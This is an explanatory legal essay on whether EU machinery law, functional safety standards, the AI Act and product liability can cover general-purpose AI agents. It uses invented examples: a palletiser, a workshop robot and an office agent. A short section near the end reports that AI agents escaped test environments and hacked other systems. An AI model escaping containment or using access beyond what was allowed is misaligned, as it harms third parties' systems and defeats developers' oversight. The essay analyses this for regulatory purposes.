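# Whether machinery and automation safety rules can cover general-purpose AI agents

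## How machine safety rules work, and why general-purpose agents are a problem for them

In the European Union, a manufacturer must show that its machines meet the safety requirements in EU law before it sells them. For most kinds of machine, no authority inspects the product first. The manufacturer identifies the dangers, deals with them, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the machine. Separate functional safety standards cover the control and protective systems that keep a machine from hurting people, and product liability law lets people claim compensation when a defective product harms them.

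All of these rules were developed for equipment with a fixed job, such as a press or a saw. A general-purpose AI agent is a system built on a broadly capable AI model that plans and carries out many-step tasks with tools or a robot body. It gets its task after the sale, from a user or from its own planning. Whether the rules can cover such a system is an open question in European law, and a pressing one because new machinery and liability rules both start to apply between December 2026 and January 2027.

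### The European method

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It contains a long annex of "essential health and safety requirements", most of them broad. For example, a machine must not start unexpectedly, a fault in its control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing it holds may fall or fly out. Details such as the height of a fence or the reaction time of a sensor come from harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations draft at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A manufacturer who follows such a standard gains a legal presumption that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. If the organisations fail to deliver a standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

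A list in the Machinery Regulation determines how much outside scrutiny a machine gets before sale. The manufacturer of an unlisted machine carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets the requirements, alone. For some listed categories, such as portable chainsaws and hand-loaded band saws, the manufacturer may also do this alone, but only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. Six other listed categories always need a notified body, including vehicle servicing lifts and machinery in which certain machine-learning systems carry out safety functions.

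Once the assessment is complete, the manufacturer draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the machine's compliance. It then affixes the CE mark and keeps the technical file for at least ten years. Afterwards, national market surveillance authorities can demand the file, and the source code if they need it to check compliance. They can have a machine corrected, withdrawn or recalled, even one that meets every essential requirement if they find that it still presents a risk.

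### The risk assessment loop

To get from the broad requirements to a finished machine, the manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment for every product. An invented but ordinary example is a palletiser, in which a robot arm at the end of a food factory's packing line lifts cartons of up to 20 kilograms off a conveyor and stacks them on pallets. An integrator, a firm that turns general components such as robot arms into finished installations for particular jobs, bought the arm, programmed the stacking patterns and put a steel fence around it. The operator picks a pattern from a menu, and no part of the palletiser learns.

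The integrator is the manufacturer of the finished installation, and under the Machinery Regulation it works through five steps:

1. Set the limits of the machine. These include its intended use, meaning use in accordance with the instructions, and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the instructions that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. The palletiser stacks cartons of known weights on pallets of known size. A predictable misuse is a worker climbing in to free a jammed carton while the line is running.
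2. Identify the hazards. The arm could crush someone against a pallet, or drop a carton on them.
3. Estimate the risks, from the severity of the possible injury and the probability that it happens.
4. Evaluate the risks, to decide whether they need reducing.
5. Remove the hazards or reduce the risks.

The process is iterative because a protective measure can create new hazards. A fence keeps people out, but it can also trap someone inside with the robot arm, so the integrator repeats the process with the fence in place.

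The law sets the order of measures for the last step. The manufacturer first tries to remove the hazard through design, or at least to make the risk as small as the design allows, for example by giving the arm no more speed and reach than the stacking needs. It then adds protection against the remaining risks, such as the fence and a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate. Finally, it tells users about any risks that are left and what training or protective equipment they need. The manufacturer therefore cannot use a warning sign in place of a fence it could have built. Where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective in full, the design must come as close to it as possible.

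### What functional safety and product liability add

The switch on the palletiser's gate may itself fail. If its contacts weld shut, the arm keeps moving after the gate opens, and a worker who trusts the switch is in more danger than one working without a switch. The switch performs a safety function, which carries out a protective measure and could raise the risk if it fails. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such control and protective systems working correctly. Its basic standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, adds reliability requirements to the risk assessment. Engineers specify what each safety function must do and how rarely it may fail dangerously, using four safety integrity levels, and must then show that the hardware and software meet the required level. That level depends on how much risk the function has to reduce, so engineers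 must again start with the hazards of a particular application.

Product liability law applies after someone has been harmed. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer by proving that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product in its own right. The directive also ties liability to the safety rules. If a claimant shows that a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm in question, the court presumes a defect unless the defendant rebuts the presumption.

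### When the new rules start

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. There is no transitional period, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health. Manufacturers place machines on the market under the old directive until 19 January, and machines that lawfully reached the market by then may stay on sale.

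The new liability rules cover products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products that arrived on 9 December itself under neither the old directive nor the new one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Older products stay under the 1985 liability directive, so that directive would still apply if a robot that reached the market in November 2026 injured someone in 2030.

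Rules written specifically for AI in machinery come later still. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended both the EU's Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the machinery annex. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, so the new machinery rules may apply without them for up to eighteen months.

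Manufacturers also lack some of the usual guidance on interpreting the rules. As of November 2026, the Commission had released four chapters of its official guide, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page from a seller of CE software. The chapters on AI-based safety functions and autonomous mobile machines, which makers of AI-driven robots would turn to first, were unfinished.

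The Commission intends to carry over the vast majority of existing standards from the old directive, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, the construction equipment industry association's account of an April 2026 meeting. That spares most manufacturers trouble, but much of the detail will come from standards written for an earlier generation of machines. The average European standard takes six years to develop, and The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes a Commission plan of October 2026 to cut that to four. The general laws behind the CE method are also under review. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists three of them, on standardisation, the common framework for product rules and market surveillance, which the Commission has grouped as a "European product act".

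### What a general-purpose agent is

AI agents have no standard definition, but there is a common way to build them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop around a large language model. At each step the model chooses whether to reply in text or call a tool, such as a web browser, a command line, a payment service or another agent. The software adds the tool's output to the model's input, and the model chooses again. Nobody programs the sequence of steps in advance. A robot body fits into the same loop, with movements replacing some of the tool calls and camera images replacing some of the outputs.

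An agent is general-purpose because of the range of its tasks and tools. Hong and colleagues contrast it with a domain-specific agent, such as an airline reservations agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot use the internet or run its own code. Their examples of general-purpose agents include ChatGPT's agent mode and Microsoft's Copilot in Windows, which read the screen and operate the keyboard and mouse, and Claude Code and OpenClaw, which edit files, run commands and use the internet. Businesses also use agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that check invoices and trigger payments, modify customers' orders, screen job applicants and deploy code.

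Nannini and colleagues point out that "agent" is not a legal category in the AI Act. They identify agents by five traits: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside the conversation, and adjusts its plan based on the results. The agent's planning therefore determines much of the task, even when a user has stated the goal.

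Two more invented products illustrate this. The workshop robot is a wheeled machine with one arm, cameras and a microphone, which its maker sells to small repair and joinery shops. It has no fence and works among people. Its instructions describe its use as "general assistance in a workshop", and the owner gives it spoken commands, such as to bring the cordless drill, sweep up the shavings or hold a board while the glue sets. A general-purpose model turns each command into a plan and the plan into movements. A separate laser scanner slows the robot when a person comes near and stops it when the person comes closer. The robot stores what it learns about the shop's layout, and the maker sends it software updates over the internet.

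The office agent is software with no body. A small firm subscribes to it and gives it an email account, a browser and a payment account with a monthly limit. An employee tells it that the firm needs a cheaper packaging supplier and would like a trial order. The agent searches the web, writes to suppliers, compares their replies and pays one of them. In one variant, the firm also gives the agent a login to a factory's control software so it can reschedule production when a delivery is late. The login also lets it change the speed of a conveyor or restart a line, including the one that feeds the palletiser.

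### The argument that the rules cannot cover such agents

The case against the existing frameworks fits into four steps.

1. Machinery law, functional safety standards and product liability each judge safety against a task or use that someone wrote down before the sale.
2. A general-purpose agent gets its task after the sale.
3. Nothing else does the work of that written task: neither a later definition of the task, nor a limit on the agent's actions, nor a human supervisor, nor liability after harm.
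4. So the frameworks cannot cover general-purpose agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the frameworks can cover agents has to show what is wrong with at least one premise.

Risk assessment is the clearest example of how the rules depend on a written task. The palletiser's integrator can describe its use in a page, then use that description to list the hazards, estimate the risks and choose a fence. The maker of the workshop robot can write "general assistance in a workshop", but must then estimate the severity and probability of injury from fetching a drill, an open tin of solvent, a grinder that is still spinning, or an object the company didn't anticipate. Those estimates depend on the request, which comes months after the assessment.

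Lawyers have made a related complaint about the AI Act. According to scholarship cited by Nannini and colleagues, the Act assumes discrete products, static risks and fixed roles, and these assumptions are harder to maintain when a system adapts, delegates and acts through chains of tools. Nannini and colleagues' own conclusion is narrower than step 4. They hold that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, which leaves open whether agents could meet them if their providers can trace the changes.

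Engineers seem to need a known task too. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The few benchmarks with verifiable rules were all for domain-specific agents, whose bounded jobs make it possible to list what must not happen. The review covers benchmarks that researchers have built, so it is better evidence of current habits than of what engineers could achieve for a general-purpose agent if they tried.

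Most of the dispute is over step 3, because people already use, or could use, each of the substitutes rejected there. An integrator or user could write down the task after the sale, but according to the argument, a sentence spoken in a busy workshop comes with no hazard analysis, and few workshop owners could supply one. Engineers could instead limit what the agent does in every task, by capping the robot's speed and force or by blocking payments above a certain sum. But the same slow movement is harmless with a cup of water in the gripper and dangerous with a cup of acid, so limits that ignore the task will miss some of the danger. A human supervisor could step in, but only if they notice in time and are still paying attention after a hundred uneventful hours. Liability gives the maker a reason to be careful, but courts apply it only after somebody has been harmed, and it doesn't give the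 maker's engineers a test that the robot has to pass before it leaves the factory.

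## Which agents the machinery rules and the AI Act reach

Machinery law applies to an agent if it has a moving body or is sold to protect people from a machine. The AI Act also applies to agents that are only software, but most of its duties cover only "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. In July 2026 the EU changed how the two laws divide the regulation of AI in machines. Under the new arrangement, fewer AI-specific duties apply to the workshop robot than its dangers would suggest.

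### What counts as machinery

Under the main definition in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, machinery is an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves. The assembly has, or will have, a drive system other than direct human or animal effort, and its parts are "joined together for a specific application".

The palletiser meets all four. The regulation also treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole, so the integrator assesses the arm together with any conveyor it controls.

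The workshop robot clearly meets the first three, since it has wheels, an arm and motors. The fourth is in doubt because "general assistance in a workshop" does not sound like a specific application, so someone could argue that the robot is not machinery. On that reading, a robot that can only fetch drills would fall under machinery law, but one that can also handle solvent would not. Exempting the more versatile machine would defeat the regulation's stated aim of a high level of protection for people's health and safety.

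The phrase is better read as separating finished machines from components. The regulation uses the same words to define partly completed machinery, which "cannot in itself perform a specific application". A robot arm without a gripper is the usual example. The workshop robot can fetch a drill on the day it arrives, and its other abilities do not make it less complete. A woodworking machine that both saws and planes is still a machine. The workshop robot is therefore very probably machinery, although the wording shows that the legislators had a known job in mind.

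The 2023 text also covers a machine that lacks only the software for "the specific application foreseen by the manufacturer". If the maker of the workshop robot ships the body first and the owner downloads the model on first start, the body is already machinery when it leaves the factory. The clause fits less well if a company sells a robot body as an open platform and lets buyers load any model, because the company has foreseen no particular application. That body is not clearly partly completed machinery either, since that category covers only assemblies meant to be built into other machinery or equipment.

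Safety components are the one route by which pure software can come under the regulation as a product in its own right. The software must meet four conditions:

- Its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- The maker sells it independently of the machine.
- Its failure would endanger people.
- The machine could work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

A separately sold program that detects hands near a saw blade and stops the blade would qualify. The model that steers the workshop robot would not, because it comes inside the robot, the robot cannot work without it, and its purpose is to carry out tasks.

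The regulation excludes cars, aircraft, weapons and several other groups that have their own rules. Two exclusions matter for agents. The first covers information technology equipment and household appliances for domestic use, as far as the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives apply to them. This excludes the server that runs the office agent, even though its fan is a moving part. A maker that sold the workshop robot for housework could also try to argue that it is a household appliance. The second covers machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A prototype of the workshop robot is excluded while engineers test it in their own laboratory, but probably not once they lend it to a joinery shop for a month.

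The office agent fails the first element of the definition because it has no parts to link. It is not a safety component either, because it is not sold to protect people. A login to the factory's control software would let the agent restart the line that feeds the palletiser, but it would not make the agent part of the machine, just as it would not make a human production planner part of it. The agent's maker therefore has no duties under machinery law. The factory may have duties, because some changes to a machine after its sale require a new conformity assessment, and connecting a line to a new source of commands may be one of them.

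### How the 2026 amendment divides the field

The AI Act's Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in Section A products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, must meet the Act's own requirements. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, the Act leaves nearly everything to the legislation for that sector. A 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

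For high-risk AI in machines, only these parts of the AI Act still apply:

- **Article 6(1)**, which determines whether the AI is high-risk.
- **Article 60a**, a new provision under which member states may let companies test such AI in real conditions before sale, under a testing plan agreed with the authorities.
- **Articles 102 to 112**, which mostly amend other laws and deal with transition and review.
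- **Articles 57 to 59**, on supervised test environments called regulatory sandboxes, but only after the EU has written the high-risk requirements into machinery law.

This limit covers only high-risk systems in machines, so the company that supplies the general-purpose model inside a robot keeps its own duties under the Act. If the AI in a machine is not high-risk, the Act's general provisions still apply, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Read literally, the limit exempts high-risk systems in machines from that duty.

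The Commission is due to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it in a law. These acts take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within two months, or four if either asks for more time. They must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and reflect its requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

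The amendment does not carry over Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for businesses that use high-risk systems and requires employers to tell workers before introducing one. The omission fits a regulation about the design and construction of machines, but it means that machinery law will not include these duties.

The Commission had started work on a draft, according to Ståhl and Romani's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), but did not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Until machinery standards on AI exist, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This is of limited help because the Commission has yet to write most of those requirements. The AI Act standards are late as well. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues reported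 that only the one on quality management had completed its public enquiry, and that the European standardisation organisations were aiming to finish by the end of the year. The ordinary safety requirements for machines apply throughout, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

### The model that steers the workshop robot

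AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product or a safety component of one, and that product requires a third-party conformity assessment.

The AI Act has its own definition of a safety component, separate from the one in the Machinery Regulation. It is also wider, because the component need not be sold separately and may be essential to the machine. The 2026 amendment kept the definition's two routes and clarified the first:

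1. The component fulfils a safety function, which now explicitly means that "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property.
2. The component's failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The first route depends on the AI's purpose, as stated by the company that provides it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, give the example of a computer vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. According to Recital 7 of the amendment, part of the explanatory text before the legal provisions, systems intended only for user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience have no safety function. The maker of the workshop robot can say that its model is meant to carry out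 spoken requests, which is automation, so the model is not a safety component by the first route.

Under a new Article 6(1a) of the AI Act, AI used only for the "non-safety related aspects" of automation and similar purposes is not a safety component. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, but it does not mention property. A faulty model that could only ruin a customer's table would therefore probably not count as a safety component, even though the general definition includes damage to property.

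The laser scanner stops the robot near people whatever the model decides, but it would not prevent a fire if the robot left a can of solvent beside a heater and drove away. The maker therefore could not rely on the scanner to show that a failure of the model endangers nobody. The European Commission's draft treats wrong outputs as failures, including misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions. In one of its examples, an AI system that chooses which parts of a field to spray with chemicals could be a safety component because it might fail to account for people nearby, even though its purpose may be to save chemicals. The draft predates the amendment, but the second route was already in the law in the same words. The draft also treats AI supplied as a remote service in the same way as AI built into the product, so running the robot's model on a distant server would not help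 the maker.

On this reading, the model is a safety component. The line between an assistance function and a safety-critical control can be hard to draw, and Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise companies to decide early which one a system is.

The workshop robot, however, does not meet the second condition. In the Commission's draft, AI in machinery is high-risk only if the machine is on the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need closer scrutiny. A listed machine meets the condition even if its manufacturer can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. The robot would be on the list if machine learning carried out one of its safety functions, but its scanner does not learn. The model that steers the robot is therefore a safety component of a machine that needs no third-party assessment, so it is not high-risk.

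The delegated acts will cover only high-risk AI. From August 2028, a camera program that only spots people and stops the robot would have to meet the new requirements on training data, robustness and human oversight, but the general-purpose model that decides where the solvent goes would not. The maker must still assess the solvent under the ordinary machinery rules, but those contain few requirements about how such a model is trained, tested or monitored. The Commission could close the gap by adding robots steered by general-purpose models to the list. To do so, it would have to find a serious inherent risk. One of the conditions for the strictest part of the list is uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods for new technologies, which fits these robots well.

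### The dispute over moving machinery

The strongest public criticism of the move came from trade unions. Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a forklift with an AI system that detects people and applies the emergency brake. In their example, the system does not detect a co-worker who walks out from behind some boxes, and only the driver's own braking prevents a collision. Nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault, because there is no record. The AI Act has binding rules on data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management, but in their view the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent for AI. The amendment therefore leaves workers without AI-specific protection until August 2028.

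The example slightly overstates the gap. Braking for a person is a safety function, so from January 2027 a notified body must examine the forklift if the system relies on machine learning of the kind the Machinery Regulation lists. The regulation's annex also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but it gives access only to the authorities, not to drivers or safety representatives.

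The objection about timing is also weaker than it looks. The AI Act's high-risk rules had never applied to machinery, and the same amendment postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028 for every product in Annex I, including lifts and toys. The rules would not have applied to a forklift until then even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

The move made the protection less certain. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied in August 2028 as already adopted. Now they depend on a delegated act that nobody outside the Commission seems to have seen. If the Commission is late, binding AI requirements will apply to manufacturers of lifts but not of forklifts. Ståhl and Romani say that standards cannot fill this gap, because they can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They want a timetable with milestones and an account of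 how each safeguard will carry over. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could one day exclude AI-supported braking. The 2026 definition does not exclude it, since such braking is meant to prevent collisions.

In recital 42 of the amendment, legislators reasoned that applying both laws to machines might lead to overlaps, and that the sector's specific nature calls for a sectoral approach with the same level of protection. The practical benefit, according to EUROGIP, is that a manufacturer should not have to carry out one conformity assessment for its AI safety component under the AI Act and another for the whole machine under machinery law. Ståhl and Romani attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, which wanted simpler compliance to help European competitiveness. The commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sides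 with the legislators and describes the protection as "relocated" rather than dropped.

Ståhl and Romani claim that the EU could have dealt with duplicate work without moving machinery, and two facts support them. The AI Act already let manufacturers build AI checks into their existing risk and quality management, which the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 described as "avoiding any possible duplication of compliance efforts". For products that remain in Section A, the amendment itself provides for a single assessment covering both laws. The better argument for the move is that requirements written for machines could be more precise than requirements that must also suit recruitment software, but whether they will be depends on the delegated act. The way the change came about did not build confidence, either. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German commission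 for occupational safety and standardisation, says that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

### Software-only agents

Whether the AI Act treats an agent without a body as high-risk usually depends on whether its use appears in Annex III. The annex lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. A provider can still show that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment before the system reaches the market.

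The deciding factor is the agent's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. Evidence of that purpose comes from the instructions, technical documentation, sales materials and public statements. The table applies this to the office agent, and its middle three rows use the categories of Nannini and colleagues.

| Use the provider intends | Position under the AI Act |
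|---|---|
| Compare suppliers and pay for a trial order | Not in Annex III |
| Rank job applicants | High-risk (employment) |
| Judge whether a person should get credit | High-risk (creditworthiness) |
| Answer customers and issue refunds | High-risk only if it feeds into certain credit or insurance decisions |
| Reschedule a food factory's production | Not in Annex III; a safety component in, for example, an electricity or water supply would be |

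A general-purpose agent could do all five. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The maker of the office agent must therefore either exclude recruitment and credit decisions clearly in all its materials or meet the high-risk requirements. A vague description such as "general assistance" makes the risk assessment under machinery law harder to carry out, and under the draft guidelines it also adds legal duties.

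The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor.

A customer can also make an agent high-risk. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the maker of the office agent has excluded recruitment and the small firm uses it to rank applicants anyway, the firm may become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If it did, the small firm could have a provider's duties without the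 information it needs to carry them out. The draft does not address whether a single request from one employee changes a system's intended purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Two legal studies from 2026 agree that the AI Act applies to agents but is a poor fit for them, though they disagree about how serious the problem is. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. They share the complaint that the Act assumes discrete systems, stable risks and fixed roles, assumptions that fit agents poorly. They also find the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) conceptually ill-suited to agents, although robustness comes closest to what matters.

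Their opening example is close to the office agent. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, choosing stock and setting prices. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A later version with better oversight did well in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a shop is not an Annex III use, and under the Commission's draft, purely financial loss does not count as endangering anyone's safety. An agent could therefore fail like this every day without becoming high-risk. That is defensible when the losses are trivial, but it means the high-risk category does not cover the most obvious risk with the office agent, which is that it spends the firm's money badly.

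Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic and think the framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle. They advise providers to start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, since these determine which laws apply. For the office agent, this list would include the factory login. The list would not supply the missing rules, however. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents.

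Even a complete inventory would not make the version with the login high-risk, because a food factory is not critical infrastructure. The Commission's draft says that add-ons and remote services can be safety components, but only if the AI is, or is meant to be, part of the machine, and the agent's maker never meant it to be part of a conveyor. Even if the maker advertised a connection to factory software, the production line would still have to be on the list of machines that need closer scrutiny, and ordinary conveyors and palletisers are not on it. If the agent restarts the line while a worker is freeing a jammed carton, the worker's protection comes from the palletiser's gate switch and the factory's decisions about access.

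The AI Act also places duties on the companies that make the underlying models, whatever the agent is for. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have more. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a model. These providers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. These duties apply to the models behind both the workshop robot and the office agent, but because they address large-scale risks, they are unlikely to affect whether a robot puts a can of solvent in a safe place.

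Supervision is also split. The AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group built both the system and its general-purpose model. If the office agent comes from a start-up that uses another company's model, national authorities supervise it. National authorities also supervise AI in machinery, even if the robot's maker built the model. The amendment refers directly to agents only once, in a list of codes that describe which AI technologies a notified body is competent to assess. The list includes "agentic AI" under emerging technologies but doesn't define it.

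### Agents that escape from tests

The AI Act's reach also depends on when an agent comes under it. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

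The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover such tests (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. It defines this as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data and check conformity.

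An escaped agent fits neither description well. The developer planned a test in a simulated environment, which supports the exemption. But the agent broke into other people's computers, which were in ordinary use, and the limit on real-world testing seems meant to prevent that kind of harm. The exemption also concerns testing before release, so it would be harder to rely on if the model was already on sale.

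## Intended use and the "defined task"

The argument against the existing rules assumes that they judge safety against a task or use written down before the sale, and that a general-purpose agent gets its task afterwards. In machinery law, both premises are only partly true. A manufacturer must describe a use, but the law does not say how precisely, and the use need not be a single task. The maker of the workshop robot also decides much before the sale, such as the arm's speed and the weight it can lift. But the maker cannot know which object the robot will carry to which place, and much of the danger depends on that.

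### What the manufacturer has to write down

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation defines intended use as use that follows the instructions for use, and reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from them in a way that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer decides which uses are intended because it writes the instructions, but it does not decide which misuse is predictable.

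Together the two set the limits of the machine for the risk assessment and determine how many of the safety requirements apply. Most requirements bind the manufacturer only if the hazard exists when people use the machine under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw, or in foreseeable abnormal situations. The palletiser's integrator specifies that the machine stacks closed cartons of up to 20 kilograms, so it does not have to protect anyone from splashing acid.

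A narrow description of intended use saves the maker work only if the robot actually refuses tasks outside it. Suppose the maker of the workshop robot writes that it carries hand tools of up to three kilograms. An owner who sends it for a tin of solvent is then misusing it. But people will predictably ask other things of a robot that understands speech, so the maker still has to assess the solvent as foreseeable misuse. The regulation also requires a design that prevents abnormal use if that use would create a risk, and it forbids sales literature that contradicts the instructions on health and safety.

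### Whether "whatever the user asks" can be an intended use

The maker could instead write that the robot does whatever the user asks, within reason. Nothing in the regulation rules this out. It requires the instructions to contain "a description of the intended use" but sets no minimum level of detail. Many ordinary products have open-ended uses, such as a forklift, which moves any load within its rated capacity.

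The regulation also allows for machines that do several things. If one control can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. The workshop robot could meet that requirement by displaying on a screen how it interpreted a spoken command and waiting for the user to confirm.

Tractors are a closer comparison, since a farmer can use the same tractor to pull a plough and to power a wood chipper. Agricultural tractors have their own EU law, but the Machinery Regulation covers "interchangeable equipment", which an operator attaches to a tractor or another machine already in service to change its function or add a new one. So EU law already accepts machines that gain functions after they are sold.

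But a plough has its own manufacturer, risk assessment and CE mark, so the tractor's new function comes with an assessment, unlike a new task given to a robot by a spoken sentence in a workshop. A person using a knife or a forklift also chooses each movement and can usually see what is about to happen, so a forklift driver who finds a stack unstable can leave it alone. In the workshop robot, the model makes those choices, and the maker has to assess them along with the strength of the arm and the brakes.

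"Within reason" does not solve this. A shop assistant can apply such a limit case by case, but an engineer cannot test a robot against it until someone has listed what is unreasonable. The phrase is probably lawful as a description, but it brings everything a sensible owner might request into the intended use, and the maker must reduce the risks of all of it before the sale. The first premise is therefore too strong, at least for machinery law. The law requires a written use, which can be very broad, and the difficulty is that the maker must finish the risk assessment for that use before anyone has made a request.

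### How the list of hazards grows

A small example shows how hard that is. Suppose the maker considers only 50 objects, 10 actions (such as carrying, pouring and holding) and 5 places in the shop. For each combination, an engineer spends ten minutes estimating how badly someone could be hurt and how likely that is.

| What each entry describes | Calculation | Entries | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
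| One object, one action, one place | 50 × 10 × 5 | 2,500 | About 420 hours |
| The same, with one of the other objects nearby | 2,500 × 49 | 122,500 | About 20,400 hours |
| Two actions in a row, each with its own object and place | 2,500 × 2,500 | 6,250,000 | About 1.04 million hours |

One engineer could finish the 2,500 entries in about ten weeks. But that list would miss dangers that come from two objects together, such as the tin of solvent beside the heater. A list of all two-step sequences would take one person more than 600 years, and clearing a bench takes more than two steps.

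In practice, engineers group hazards instead of assessing every combination separately. A single entry for flammable things near heat covers solvent, paint thinner and oily rags. If the maker sorts the 50 objects into six groups and the 10 actions into four, the 2,500 entries shrink to 120. Grouping is a good answer to the claim that the list is endless.

However, a rule for a whole group, such as keeping flammable things away from heat, protects people only if the robot's model recognises what is flammable. A jam jar of solvent looks much like a jam jar of water, so the engineer has to estimate how often the model will mistake one for the other in shops the maker has never seen. That estimate is much harder to make than the list, and it is the part of a risk assessment for a general-purpose robot that is most likely to fail.

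### When the agent makes the harmful plan

Suppose the owner says, "Clear the bench before the customer comes." The robot puts an open tin of solvent on a shelf above the heater, and the vapour catches fire. Reasonably foreseeable misuse covers only what people do with a machine, and the owner's request was in line with the instructions, so there was no misuse. The robot's plan was not an intended use either, since no instructions describe it, even though the owner was using the robot as intended.

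Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, raise a similar objection to the AI Act, where a system's "intended purpose" plays much the same role as intended use in machinery law. They argue that because nobody programs an agent's steps in advance, every intermediate action is "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer", so a static purpose and a notion of foreseeable misuse cannot cover these actions.

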